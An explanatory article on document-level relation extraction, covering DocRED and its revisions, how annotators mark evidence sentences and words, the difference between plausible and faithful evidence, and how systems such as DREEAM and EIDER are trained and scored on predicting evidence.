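# Do document-level relation extraction models rely on the evidence people would cite?

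## The task, and what counts as evidence

Relation extraction turns text into structured facts. Each fact is a triple of a head (the thing the fact concerns), a relation and a tail, such as (Victor Hugo, born in, Besançon). These triples fill knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) lists search engines, recommendation systems and scientific discovery among the uses of these graphs. Much of the earlier research covered only relations within one sentence. Document-level relation extraction aims to find every relation that a whole document supports between pairs of named entities, including relations that no single sentence states.

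A short Wikipedia text shows why the whole document matters. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *DocRED*, introduced their dataset of that name with an article on Kungliga Hovkapellet, the Swedish royal court orchestra. Abridged, its five sentences are:

1. The orchestra at first belonged to the Royal Court in Stockholm, the capital of Sweden.
2. Its early members were musicians and singers.
3. Women joined from 1727.
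4. From 1731 the orchestra gave public concerts at Riddarhuset in Stockholm.
5. Gustav III of Sweden founded the Royal Swedish Opera in 1773, and the orchestra has belonged to it since.

In which country is Riddarhuset? No sentence gives the answer. A reader has to combine sentence 4, which places Riddarhuset in Stockholm, with sentence 1, which makes Stockholm the capital of Sweden. The dataset records that relation, and a simpler one from the same article, like this:

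| Head | Relation | Tail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddarhuset | country | Sweden | sentences 1 and 4 |
| Kungliga Hovkapellet | part of | Royal Swedish Opera | sentence 5 |

The last column holds a human rationale, the part of the text that annotators marked as justifying the relation. DocRED's annotators marked whole sentences, called evidence sentences. *Did the Models Understand Documents?* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2023) introduced a later dataset, DocRED-HWE, in which people marked individual evidence words.

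### DocRED and the models that researchers train on it

DocRED consists of the introductions to 5,053 Wikipedia articles, labelled using 96 relation types. *DREEAM* (Ma, Wang and Okazaki, 2023) reports that an average document has 8 sentences, 19.5 entities and 12.5 labelled relations, and that an average relation has 1.6 evidence sentences. Yao and colleagues report that at least 40.7% of facts need more than one sentence.

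DocRED's labels are far from complete. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) reports that a set of 998 documents has 12,275 labeled relations in DocRED and 34,631 in Re-DocRED, a later revision. Scoring against the DocRED labels counts a model's correct relation as an error if the original annotators missed it.

Most direct studies of evidence in this task date from 2021 to 2024 and concern fine-tuned encoders, which are language models of modest size trained first on general text and then on labelled documents. A typical one is ATLOP, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues presented in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling* (2020). Many later systems built on it.

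ATLOP places an asterisk before and after every mention of every entity. The encoder processes the document once and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. It mixes information between tokens using a set of weights called attention. ATLOP then merges the vectors at the opening asterisks of an entity's mentions, so that "Kungliga Hovkapellet" and "Royal Court Orchestra" share one vector. For each entity pair, it adds a context vector, which is a weighted average of the document's token vectors in which a token counts for more if both entities attend to it strongly.

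A classifier uses these vectors to compute one score per relation type, plus a score for an artificial threshold class. The system outputs every relation that scores above the threshold, or "no relation" if none does. One pair can receive several labels. For example, the correct labels for the politician John Stanistreet and the city of Bendigo are "place of birth" and "place of death". A document with 20 entities has 380 ordered pairs, so with 96 relation types the classifier computes 36,480 relation scores, nearly all of which should fall below the threshold.

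Researchers usually score the output by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's relations that the annotators also listed, and recall is the share of the annotators' relations that the model found. An early model that Yao and colleagues compared with human performance had a precision of 55.6% and a recall of 52.6%, for an F1 of 54.1%.

The grade does not depend on how the model arrived at a relation, and the scoring procedure does not tie the relation to a sentence. The vectors include information from the entity names, and a familiar name can be enough to predict the label. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the dataset without stating the relation.

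### Three ways to obtain a model's evidence

The scores come without reasons, so researchers need a further step to obtain the model's evidence. The kind of predicted evidence they obtain varies between studies, but all of it is called "evidence".

Some systems are trained to output evidence sentences. DREEAM, for example, keeps ATLOP's architecture but trains its attention to favour the sentences that annotators marked. At test time it outputs the sentences whose share of attention passes a fixed threshold. Evidence F1 applies the ordinary F1 measure to such output. Suppose a system picked every sentence in the orchestra article that mentions Riddarhuset or Sweden, a heuristic that Yao and colleagues tried as a baseline. It would return sentences 1, 4 and 5, while the annotators marked only 1 and 4. Precision is two thirds, recall is 1, and evidence F1 for this relation is 0.8. A high evidence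 F1 shows that the system has learned which sentences annotators mark, but not that its relation scores depend on those sentences.

Attribution methods need no such training. They score each input word by its estimated contribution to a finished prediction, and the highest-scoring words serve as the predicted evidence. Chen and colleagues compared such words with human evidence words. Tang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons*, ranked sentences by their average word score. These methods compute scores without using human evidence marks, so a mismatch between the two can be informative about the model, but only as far as the attribution method is accurate.

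A third route is to have a large language model quote a passage or list sentence numbers in a written explanation. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested a prompt that gives the model the question, the answer and the numbered text, and asks for the sentences that support the answer. Finding support for an answer already given is a different task from working the answer out.

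Researchers disagree about how much such citations reveal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behavior more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when they saw its explanations. The gain is modest, but it shows that written explanations carry some information about what a model will do.

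### Plausible evidence and faithful evidence

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Research on relation extraction usually measures plausibility by agreement with a human rationale, for example using evidence F1.

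Agreement with people cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that if people understood the model well enough to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, they would not need the explanation. They also advised against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies what the model computes, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

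A model given the orchestra article might have learned from its training data to associate "Riddarhuset" with "Sweden". It would then correctly output "country", and an accurate attribution method would give the top scores to the two names and perhaps a comma. That evidence is faithful, but no reader would accept it, because the names alone do not state where the building is.

Chen and colleagues give an example from DocRED in which a model correctly predicted the relation "country of citizenship" between the gymnast Věra Čáslavská and "Czech". People relied on the words "their nation", while the model's top-ranked words included "and", the gymnast's own name and "1960". Her name and "their nation" are in the same sentence, so a comparison of whole sentences would have counted the model's evidence as overlapping with people's.

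The imaginary model could also have a second output, trained on annotators' marks, that names sentences 1 and 4. A reader who checked those sentences would find that they support the fact, but the relation score would still come from the name. The evidence would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general case, in which a separate component learns from human explanations to write its own, and note that these explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

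Human explanations have a similar weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

If human agreement cannot establish faithfulness, an experiment on the model might. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, proposed two measurements. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the predicted evidence. Then

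- comprehensiveness $= m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$, the fall in probability when the evidence is deleted from the text;
- sufficiency $= m(x) - m(r)$, the fall in probability when the evidence is all that remains.

Good evidence has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it weakens the prediction, but a low sufficiency score, because the prediction changes little when the model sees only that evidence.

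Suppose, using invented numbers for the orchestra article, that the model gives "country" a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without sentences 1 and 4, and 0.85 on those two sentences alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, which both look excellent. But the model that relies on names could produce the same figures. Riddarhuset occurs only in sentence 4, so deleting that sentence removes the name along with the statement, and keeping the two sentences keeps both names. Deleting whole sentences therefore cannot distinguish reliance on a statement from reliance on the names in it. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to remove the words that express the relation and keep the names.

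Tang and colleagues built sufficiency into their extraction method. They fed their model the top-ranked sentence, then the top two, and so on, until it repeated its original prediction with at least 80% of the original probability. The caveat about names also applies to the resulting set of sentences.

Both scores can also be inflated, because a model can detect that pieces of a text have been cut out and respond differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used this to raise the comprehensiveness of attention-based evidence from 0.13 to 0.61 on a dataset of clinical trial reports, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. Scores are less suspect when nobody has tuned the model to the test, but neither score directly measures what a model uses.

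### Checking an extracted fact

The distinction matters in practice when someone must approve what a model extracted. Tang and colleagues studied extraction from radiologists' reports on brain scans. One item to extract was mass effect, meaning signs that a tumour or other mass has displaced part of the brain. Reports often imply it without using the term, for example by describing enlarged ventricles. If the system points to the right two sentences, a trained reader can confirm the finding quickly. But a system might instead infer mass effect from a suspected diagnosis elsewhere in the report, which gets the causality backwards but may still produce the right label.

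Someone checking a single fact mostly needs plausible evidence that is really in the document. A radiologist who can see the relevant sentence can judge the finding regardless of how the model reached it. Even such evidence is hard to supply. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had fourteen language models answer clinical questions from guidelines, and the best models gave exact quotations that supported about 75% of their claims. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) searched hospital discharge summaries and found supporting text for 78.2% of the diagnosis and procedure codes on file and none for 20.6%.

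A genuine quotation can also mislead, for example when it describes a symptom the patient's mother had. *VERGE* (2026), a system for extracting symptoms of colorectal cancer from clinical notes, therefore separately checks whether the quotation is in the note and whether it supports the claim.

If the cited text isn't enough to support an answer, the person checking it has to read everything. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who extract officers' names from police records covering more than 3,500 cases and over 1.5 million pages. In their tests on other document collections, the sentences a model cited were enough to reproduce its answer 65% of the time for gpt-4o-mini, 74% for gpt-4o and 53% for gemini-2-flash. All three are well behind current models.

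Faithfulness matters most for the facts that nobody checks. If a hospital samples a hundred extractions, finds good evidence beside each and accepts the other ten thousand, it is assuming that the evidence reflects how the model works. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) tested what happens when the evidence is removed. The task was to say whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as a treatment, and the system could decline to answer. An editing model rewrote 81 notes to delete the timing without leaving any sign of the deletion. One system used an unchanged clinical encoder and trained only small layers on top of it. It never declined to answer on the edited notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%.

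The notes were synthetic and came from three templates, so the figures do not carry over to real records. The templates also allowed a shortcut. A fixed rule that used only the order of the two events in the text and the number of dates reached 65.1% on the unedited notes, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common answer. A clinician who saw only this system's answers could not have told which notes still contained the timing.

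## How people mark the evidence

To tell whether a model relies on the evidence people would cite, researchers need a record of that evidence. For English documents, most of that record comes from DocRED and later projects that relabelled its articles. How the annotators worked affects what researchers can conclude when a model relies on different evidence from what the annotators marked.

### DocRED's recommend-and-revise procedure

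Tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about a short document are too many for people to answer, so Yao and colleagues had software recommend relations and asked people to revise the list. The recommendations came mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts. If a document named two things and Wikidata listed a relation between them, the software recommended that relation, whether or not the document stated it. Wikidata supplied an average of 19.9 recommendations per document, and relation extraction models added another 7.8.

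Annotators who had passed a test then reviewed the candidates. They were told to keep a relation only if the document reflected it, without relying on outside knowledge. They kept 57.2% of the candidates from Wikidata and 48.2% of those from the models. They also added relations they thought were missing and marked every sentence that supported a relation they kept. More experienced annotators reviewed the result.

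An annotator in this procedure sees the relation "Riddarhuset, country, Sweden" and then looks for support for it. The marks show how a careful reader justifies a relation, which may not be how a reader would discover it.

The marks also leave out steps that readers take for granted. Yao and colleagues analysed 3,820 relations and judged that 16.6% of them require common sense. In one example, a king gives Adelaide in marriage to William Busac in sentence 4, and the couple have four children in sentence 7. Annotators marked both sentences as evidence for the relation "spouse", but the reader has to use common sense to infer the relation from them.

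### Three sentences are usually enough

Relations in DocRED have an average of 1.6 evidence sentences, and the number varies little. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Three Sentences Are All You Need*, counted the evidence sentences for each relation. They also had annotators mark evidence in samples from two biomedical datasets: CDR, which links chemicals to the diseases they induce, and GDA, which links genes to diseases.

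| Evidence sentences | DocRED | CDR (100 relations) | GDA (93 relations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.7% | 0 | 0 |
| one | 49.7% | 68 | 66 |
| two | 34.3% | 30 | 19 |
| three | 8.4% | 0 | 3 |
| four or more | 3.8% | 2 | 5 |

About 96% of DocRED's relations have at most three evidence sentences, whether or not relations with no marked sentence are counted. The figures for the biomedical datasets, CDR and GDA, are similar but measure something slightly different, because their annotators marked only a minimal sufficient set of sentences, while DocRED's marked all supporting sentences.

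DocRED shows the difference between marking "all" the evidence and marking "just sufficient" evidence. Yao and colleagues found that 46.4% of relations have more than one marked sentence, while 40.7% of facts strictly need more than one. In the development set, 1,062 of the 12,332 relations have several marked sentences, at least one of which names both entities. One sentence would probably have been enough for some of these.

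Annotators' choices are also fairly predictable from the positions of the names. Huang and colleagues wrote rules that select sentences without considering what they assert:

- If the two entities occur within three consecutive sentences, take those sentences.
- If a chain of one or two other entities connects them, as Stockholm connects Riddarhuset to Sweden, take the sentences in the chain.
- If neither rule applies, pair each sentence that names the head with each sentence that names the tail.

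The rules selected only 2.69 sentences on average, but for 87.5% of relations the selection included every sentence that annotators had marked. A system could therefore find most of the marked sentences by tracking names, without interpreting the statements about them.

### The relations that annotators missed

*Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the revision step had worked. Two experts labelled 96 DocRED documents from scratch, checking every entity pair without seeing any recommendations. This took about half an hour per document. After the experts had settled their disagreements and the researchers had added any relations found only in DocRED, the documents had 3,308 relations, compared with 1,214 in DocRED.

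Of the 1,214 DocRED relations, 1,167 came from the software's recommendations. The original annotators added the other 47, out of 2,141 that the software had missed. Huang and colleagues blame the procedure more than the annotators. Checking a recommendation means reading about one pair of entities, but finding a missing relation means going through all the pairs, which the procedure was meant to avoid. The 47 additions look like relations that somebody noticed in passing, since about 45% of them have both entities in one sentence, compared with around 20% of all the missing relations.

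The gaps are more common for obscure things, because Wikidata covers famous ones better. DocRED lists the actor Michael Imperioli as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order*, but not of *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, which his article mentions in much the same way. Wikidata's 100 most used properties make up 55.7% of DocRED's labels on these documents, but 48.8% of the labels made from scratch.

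This bias matters for the study of evidence because the human marks are concentrated on famous pairs, whose relations a model or an annotator is most likely to know without reading the document.

The gaps also distort model scores. ATLOP, trained on DocRED, had a precision of 66.3% and a recall of 59.1% when Huang and colleagues scored it against DocRED's labels for the 96 documents. Against the new labels, its precision rose to 90.3%, because many of the predictions first counted as errors were correct, and its recall fell to 29.5%.

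### Re-DocRED added relations but not their evidence

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, kept the recommend-and-revise approach but used better recommendations. They trained three newer extraction models on part of the data and used them to propose relations for the rest, rotating the parts until all 4,053 documents were covered. Two annotators judged whether the document supported each candidate, and a third resolved conflicts. Annotators accepted 9.4 of 11.9 candidates per document in the first round. In a second round, which covered only the 1,000 evaluation documents, they accepted 6.0 of 14.1. Logical rules then added reversed relations. For example, if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A. These steps nearly tripled the number of relations in the evaluation documents.

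The new labels in Re-DocRED can change which method looks best. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* scored the same language-model outputs against both sets of labels, and a method that ranked fifth under DocRED ranked first under Re-DocRED.

However, many relations in the revised dataset, Re-DocRED, have no evidence sentences marked. Ma and colleagues counted 38,672 such relations in its training set, 45.0% of the total, compared with 3.7% in DocRED. Researchers therefore have to choose between a dataset with fairly complete relations and one with fairly complete evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained their system for Re-DocRED, they took the evidence signal from a model trained on DocRED, so the system learned from that model's predictions of what people would mark.

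A further revision, Re²-DocRED (2026), uses a language-model pipeline to expand the relation labels again. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* describes this expansion but mentions no new evidence marks. Any evidence marked by such a pipeline alone would not be a human rationale.

Newly collected human evidence exists in other languages. *Building a Japanese Document-Level Relation Extraction Dataset Assisted by Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ma, Wang and Okazaki, 2024) introduced JacRED, which has 2,000 Japanese documents and an average of 1.67 evidence sentences per relation. The annotation procedure counts the sentences containing the two displayed mentions as evidence by default, and annotators add only the other evidence sentences. The procedure therefore creates part of the agreement between evidence and name positions in JacRED.

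### From evidence sentences to evidence words

DocRED-HWE instead keeps DocRED's original relation labels and adds word-level evidence. Chen and colleagues kept the labels because people who build extraction systems usually have to work with imperfect data too. They sampled 718 documents from the validation set and asked annotators to mark every word they used to infer each relation.

Two of the instructions went beyond DocRED's. Annotators marked pronouns that refer to an entity, which DocRED does not record as mentions. A text about the politician Dwight Tillery shows why they matter: the sentence about his law degree from the University of Michigan calls him only "He". Annotators also had to mark the words in every line of reasoning that leads to the relation, since a reader who has found one tends to overlook the others. To catch omissions, Chen and colleagues passed each document from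 one annotator to the next:

1. An annotator marks the evidence words for a relation.
2. The next annotator checks whether the relation is still possible to infer with those words masked.
3. If it is, the annotator marks the words that made it possible.
4. The document moves on until an annotator has nothing to add.

If the first annotator marked only "capital" in the orchestra article, the second annotator could still read in the masked text that Riddarhuset is in Stockholm and that Stockholm is "the [masked] of Sweden". That is enough to guess the country, so the second annotator would have to mark more.

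This is the comprehensiveness test from the previous section, with a human reader in place of the model. It can show that annotators failed to mark a necessary word, but not that they marked an unnecessary one, because masking an extra word never makes a relation easier to infer. The test also leaves the entity names visible, so annotators have to disregard whatever they already know about the entities.

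Chen and colleagues removed 18 of 718 documents because of low annotation accuracy. They report that 699 remained, although 700 should have. The dataset has 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 relations, or about 3.8 per relation. At least 45.1% of the relations require more than one sentence.

In the closer reading, annotators also corrected errors in DocRED: 4 wrong relation types, 44 relations that the document did not support and 90 wrong sets of evidence sentences. Many of the 90 included sentences that merely named an entity. In the article on Taylor Swift's "I Knew You Were Trouble", the original annotators had marked the opening sentence as evidence for six relations to which it contributed only the song's title. DocRED's review had missed the 44 unsupported relations, perhaps because its annotators trusted the recommendations or already knew the facts. These numbers are small compared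 with 7,342, so most of DocRED's sentence marks needed no correction.

### What sentence marks hide

DocRED's sentences are about 25 words long on average, so a mean of 1.6 evidence sentences comes to roughly 40 words. Judging by DocRED-HWE, people needed about four of those words. A model could rely on any of the other 36 and still appear to agree with the annotators.

In the Věra Čáslavská example, the sentence containing "their nation" has 36 words. The model's top-ranked words included her name, which is in that sentence, and "1960", which is in another.

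The model's evidence covers two sentences, one of which contains the human evidence. If people would mark only that sentence, sentence-level scoring gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an evidence F1 of 0.67. Word-level scoring finds no overlap. The model therefore seems to use slightly too much text under the first score but to miss the relevant evidence under the second.

Word marks can exaggerate a disagreement between a model and people. The marked words in the examples that Chen and colleagues print do not include the names of the entity pair, so a model's reliance on those names counts as a mismatch. But people also need the names to know whose nation the sentence is about. Where a mark starts and ends is also partly a matter of taste. One annotator might mark "capital" and another "the capital of", and a model that relied on "of" would agree with only one of them.

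### How far annotators agree with each other

If two people often mark different evidence, a mismatch between a model and an annotator may not be a fault in the model. Most published figures, however, measure agreement on relations rather than on evidence. Several use kappa, a statistic that is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they agree completely.

| Annotation | Agreement on relations | Agreement on evidence |
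|---|---|---|
| DocRED | F1 of 88.0 | F1 of 73.4, for relations and evidence jointly |
| 96 documents from scratch | kappa of 0.68 | none reported |
| Re-DocRED | kappa of 0.73 and 0.66 in the two rounds | none reported |
| DocRED-HWE | none reported | none reported |
| JacRED | none reported | none reported |

For the DocRED figures, Yao and colleagues gave 100 documents to new crowd workers and scored their answers against the original annotation. The new workers saw recommendations produced in the same way as the original annotators', which probably raised agreement on relations. Their F1 was almost 15 points lower when they had to identify the evidence as well as the relations. This joint score combines disagreement about evidence with disagreement about relations, but it gives a rough ceiling, since a system that scored 73 on it would match the original annotators about as well as other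 people do.

No such ceiling exists for evidence words. Chen and colleagues report no agreement figure, and their procedure was not designed to produce one, because each annotator started from the previous annotator's marks. Repeated checking may well have made the marks more complete than one person's would be, but it does not show how a second person working independently would score against them. If that person would score 0.9, a model's low score would count heavily against it, but if they would score 0.4, much of the gap could be ordinary variation between people.

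### How good a standard the marks are

Agreement between annotators would not prove them right, since they can share a mistake. Chen and colleagues give the example that when a document mentions Obama and the US, annotators tend to label him as president even if nothing in the text supports it. This mistake is harder to make when annotators must also mark the words that support the label.

Even experts who work from the text alone make such mistakes. Tan and colleagues examined the 2,057 relations that experts annotating from scratch had added to DocRED and judged 293 of them wrong. They attributed 19.0% of these errors to common-sense bias, where the experts relied on what they remembered about well-known places and other entities. For example, one article describes the writer Alecu Russo as Moldavian and reports that he died in Iași. The experts recorded that Iași is in Moldavia, which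 the article does not state.

Another 22.1% of the errors came from what Tan and colleagues call slippery slope reasoning. An article about a secondary school lists a former pupil as "Louis Deacon (1991 - 1995)", giving the years he spent there. The experts recorded 1991 as his date of birth and 1995 as his date of death. Two years in brackets after a name usually give the person's years of birth and death, so this is the kind of shortcut that researchers criticise in models. Tan and colleagues were defending their own dataset against a rival, and they found 76 errors among the 2,067 relations they had added to the same documents, but anyone can check the school example against the text. A later section covers another way to detect answers that come from prior knowledge, which is to reveal the text to annotators gradually.

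Even correct marks pose another problem, because the marked words can contain several alternative reasons, each sufficient alone, or a single reason that fails if any part is missing. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found both kinds in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, which studied six datasets, none of them for relation extraction. Three required classifying a single text, for example as a personal attack or a positive film review. The other three required relating a text to a question or a claim.

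They dropped random words from a human rationale, a few at a time, and measured two things: how well the kept words supported the model's prediction, and how much the prediction weakened when the model saw the whole text except the kept words. If the words in a rationale are redundant, the kept words support the prediction nearly as well as the full rationale does. Removing them from the text has little effect, because the dropped words are still there and also support the prediction. If the words depend on one another, the kept words give little support on their own. Removing them still weakens the prediction, because the few dropped words left in the text are of little use without them.

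Rationales in the three classification datasets were redundant, most of all in film reviews, where one enthusiastic phrase can replace another. Rationales in the question and claim datasets were more interdependent, most clearly in a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require evidence from two to four sentences.

Relation extraction resembles the second group because it asks about a particular pair of entities. The two sentences about Riddarhuset, for example, give the country only when combined. But redundant evidence is also likely, because DocRED's annotators marked all supporting sentences and DocRED-HWE's annotators marked all lines of reasoning. If people marked two sentences and a model relied on one of them, recall is one half whether each sentence states the relation by itself or the relation follows only from both. The model relied on evidence that people would accept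 in the first case, but must have obtained the missing information elsewhere in the second. DocRED's list of sentence numbers does not distinguish the two cases.

Annotators who are told to mark all the evidence may still miss some. In the dataset of personal attacks, they were supposed to mark every attack in a comment, but Carton and colleagues show a comment in which the annotator overlooked a second insult. Deleting the marked words lowered the model's probability by only 0.001, because the remaining insult was enough. A researcher who saw only that number might conclude that the model did not use the marked words, when it may have been using evidence that the annotator missed.

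People can also mark sound evidence that a model has not learned to use. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, an annotator marked "sits" in the first sentence and "laying" in the second. Those words explain the contradiction, but the model could not reach the same prediction from them alone.

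## Systems trained to name their evidence sentences

The evidence sentences that annotators marked in DocRED can serve as training data as well as a standard for comparison. Systems trained on them output each relation with the sentences that are supposed to justify it. Some use a separate classifier to score sentences, while DREEAM takes its evidence from the attention weights that go into its relation scores.

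### A separate classifier for sentences

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built an early system of this kind, E2GRE, in *Entity and Evidence Guided Relation Extraction for DocRED*. It processes the document once per entity, with that entity's name placed in front of the text, and predicts the entity's relations to all the others. A second classifier then estimates the probability that each sentence is evidence, using a vector for the sentence, a vector for the relation, and the attention from the two entities to the sentence. The classifier is given the correct relation in training and the predicted one at test time, so E2GRE chooses its evidence after it has chosen the relation.

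Xie, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EIDER*, simplified the design. They started from ATLOP, which computes a context vector $c$ for each entity pair. EIDER compares $c$ with a vector $s$ for each sentence:

$$P(\text{sentence is evidence}) = \sigma(s W c + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The formula does not include the relation, so EIDER predicts one set of evidence per entity pair. Xie and colleagues justified this by observing that most pairs have the same evidence for all their relations. They trained the evidence classifier only on pairs with a labelled relation, about 3% of all pairs in DocRED. An unlabelled pair may have evidence for a relation outside the 96 types, so they thought the classifier should not be trained to predict no evidence for such pairs.

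*SAIS* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) again selects evidence separately for each relation. This can matter when two relations link the same pair of entities, as in DocRED's article on the artist Carl Buchheister, who was born and died in Hanover. SAIS selected the opening sentence for both relations, along with the sentence about his birth for "place of birth" and the one about his death for "place of death". A second classifier in SAIS, which selects evidence for each entity pair as EIDER's does, returned all three sentences and an irrelevant one for both relations. SAIS is also trained to recognise which names refer to the same entity and what type each entity is.

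All three systems train one encoder for both tasks, so learning to find evidence changes the vectors from which they compute relations.

### DREEAM takes evidence from attention

ATLOP already computes something that resembles evidence. Let $a_h$ be the list of attention weights from the head entity to every token in the document, and $a_t$ the same list for the tail entity. ATLOP multiplies the two lists token by token and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

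$$q = \frac{a_h \circ a_t}{a_h^\top a_t}$$

The symbol $\circ$ stands for the token-by-token product, and the denominator is the sum of those products. Each entry $q_j$ is token $j$'s share of that sum and its weight in the context vector $c = \sum_j q_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the token's vector.

This is the version of the formula that Ma and colleagues use in DREEAM. An encoder computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, and DREEAM averages them over the last three layers before multiplying. In ATLOP, Zhou and colleagues multiplied within each set of the last layer and then added the products.

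People marked sentences, so DREEAM adds up the shares of the tokens in each sentence $i$:

$$p_i = \sum_{j \in \text{sentence } i} q_j$$

DREEAM outputs every sentence with $p_i$ above 0.2. It adds no parameters to ATLOP, and Ma and colleagues measured its memory use at about a quarter of EIDER's.

Take a three-sentence version of the orchestra article:

1. The orchestra belonged to the Royal Court in Stockholm, the capital of Sweden.
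2. Its early members were musicians and singers.
3. It gave concerts at Riddarhuset in Stockholm.

The pair is Riddarhuset and Sweden, and annotators would mark sentences 1 and 3. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only two tokens in each sentence receive any attention. With invented weights, a trained model might give:

| Sentence | Token | From Riddarhuset | From Sweden | Product | Share $q$ |
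|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capital | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1 | full stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | singers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | full stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Stockholm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 3 | full stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The products sum to 0.20, so each share is its product divided by 0.20. The sentence totals are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and DREEAM outputs sentences 1 and 3.

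To train the attention, Ma and colleagues turn the human marks into a distribution $v$ of the same form, here 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$L_{\text{evidence}} = \sum_i v_i \ln \frac{v_i}{p_i}$$

For the weights in the table, the loss is $\ln(0.5/0.45)$, or about 0.11. If the attention had been mainly on the full stops before training, giving totals of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the loss would have been $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and all three sentences would have passed the threshold. Training reduces a weighted sum of the evidence loss and the relation loss. The evidence loss has a weight of 0.1 when the encoder is BERT-base, a small language model from 2018.

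DREEAM can never output more than four evidence sentences, because five attention shares above 0.2 would add up to more than 1. It also favors long sentences. If attention were spread evenly over the tokens of an eight-sentence document, a sentence of average length would get 0.125, but one twice as long would get 0.25 and count as evidence whatever it contained.

DREEAM also gives the same evidence for every relation between two entities, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If annotators marked the sentences SAIS chose for Buchheister and Hanover, the training target would be 0.50 for the opening sentence and 0.25 for each of the others. A model that matched this target perfectly would give the sentence about Buchheister's death as evidence of where he was born. This has little effect on the overall score, because only about 7% of related pairs in DocRED have more than one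 relation, according to Zhou and colleagues.

### Evidence scores on DocRED

All the systems below except the first use BERT-base, and the scores are for DocRED's development set. The first system is a recurrent network, DocRED's original baseline, and Xiao and colleagues list its figures. The last column is evidence F1 divided by relation F1.

| System | Relation F1 | Evidence F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
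| Recurrent network (2019) | 50.9 | 44.1 | 0.87 |
| E2GRE | 58.7 | 47.1 | 0.80 |
| EIDER | 62.5 | 50.7 | 0.81 |
| SAIS | 63.0 | 53.7 | 0.85 |
| DREEAM | 61.4 | 52.1 | 0.85 |
| DREEAM without evidence training | 61.0 | 42.8 | 0.70 |

Much of the shortfall in an evidence F1 near 50 comes from errors in predicting relations. Evidence F1 covers the evidence for every relation that a system outputs across a dataset. If the system misses a relation, all the evidence for it counts as missed, and if it predicts a relation that doesn't exist, every sentence it selects as evidence counts as an error. A system that selected perfect evidence for each correct relation would therefore score only about as high as its relation F1. When Xie and colleagues counted only entity pairs that do have a relation, EIDER's evidence F1 rose from 50.7 to 80.3.

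The ratio roughly separates the two kinds of error. For the crowd workers who re-annotated 100 DocRED documents, it is 73.4 divided by 88.0, or 0.83. So once these systems have found a relation, they seem to agree with the original annotators on its evidence about as well as other people do. The systems' ratio has hardly changed since 2019, which suggests that evidence scores rose mainly because systems found more relations. The measure is imperfect because newer systems may find harder relations whose evidence is also harder to identify.

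The best DREEAM model, which uses much more data and a larger encoder than BERT-base (RoBERTa-large), reached an evidence F1 of 57.3 on the test set. To get the extra data, Ma and colleagues ran a trained DREEAM model on 101,873 more Wikipedia articles that had automatic relation labels but no evidence marks. A second model learned to reproduce the first one's token weights on these articles, then trained on the human-annotated documents. With BERT-base, this procedure raised evidence F1 from 52.1 to 55.7. The second model therefore learned partly from the first model's predictions of what people would mark.

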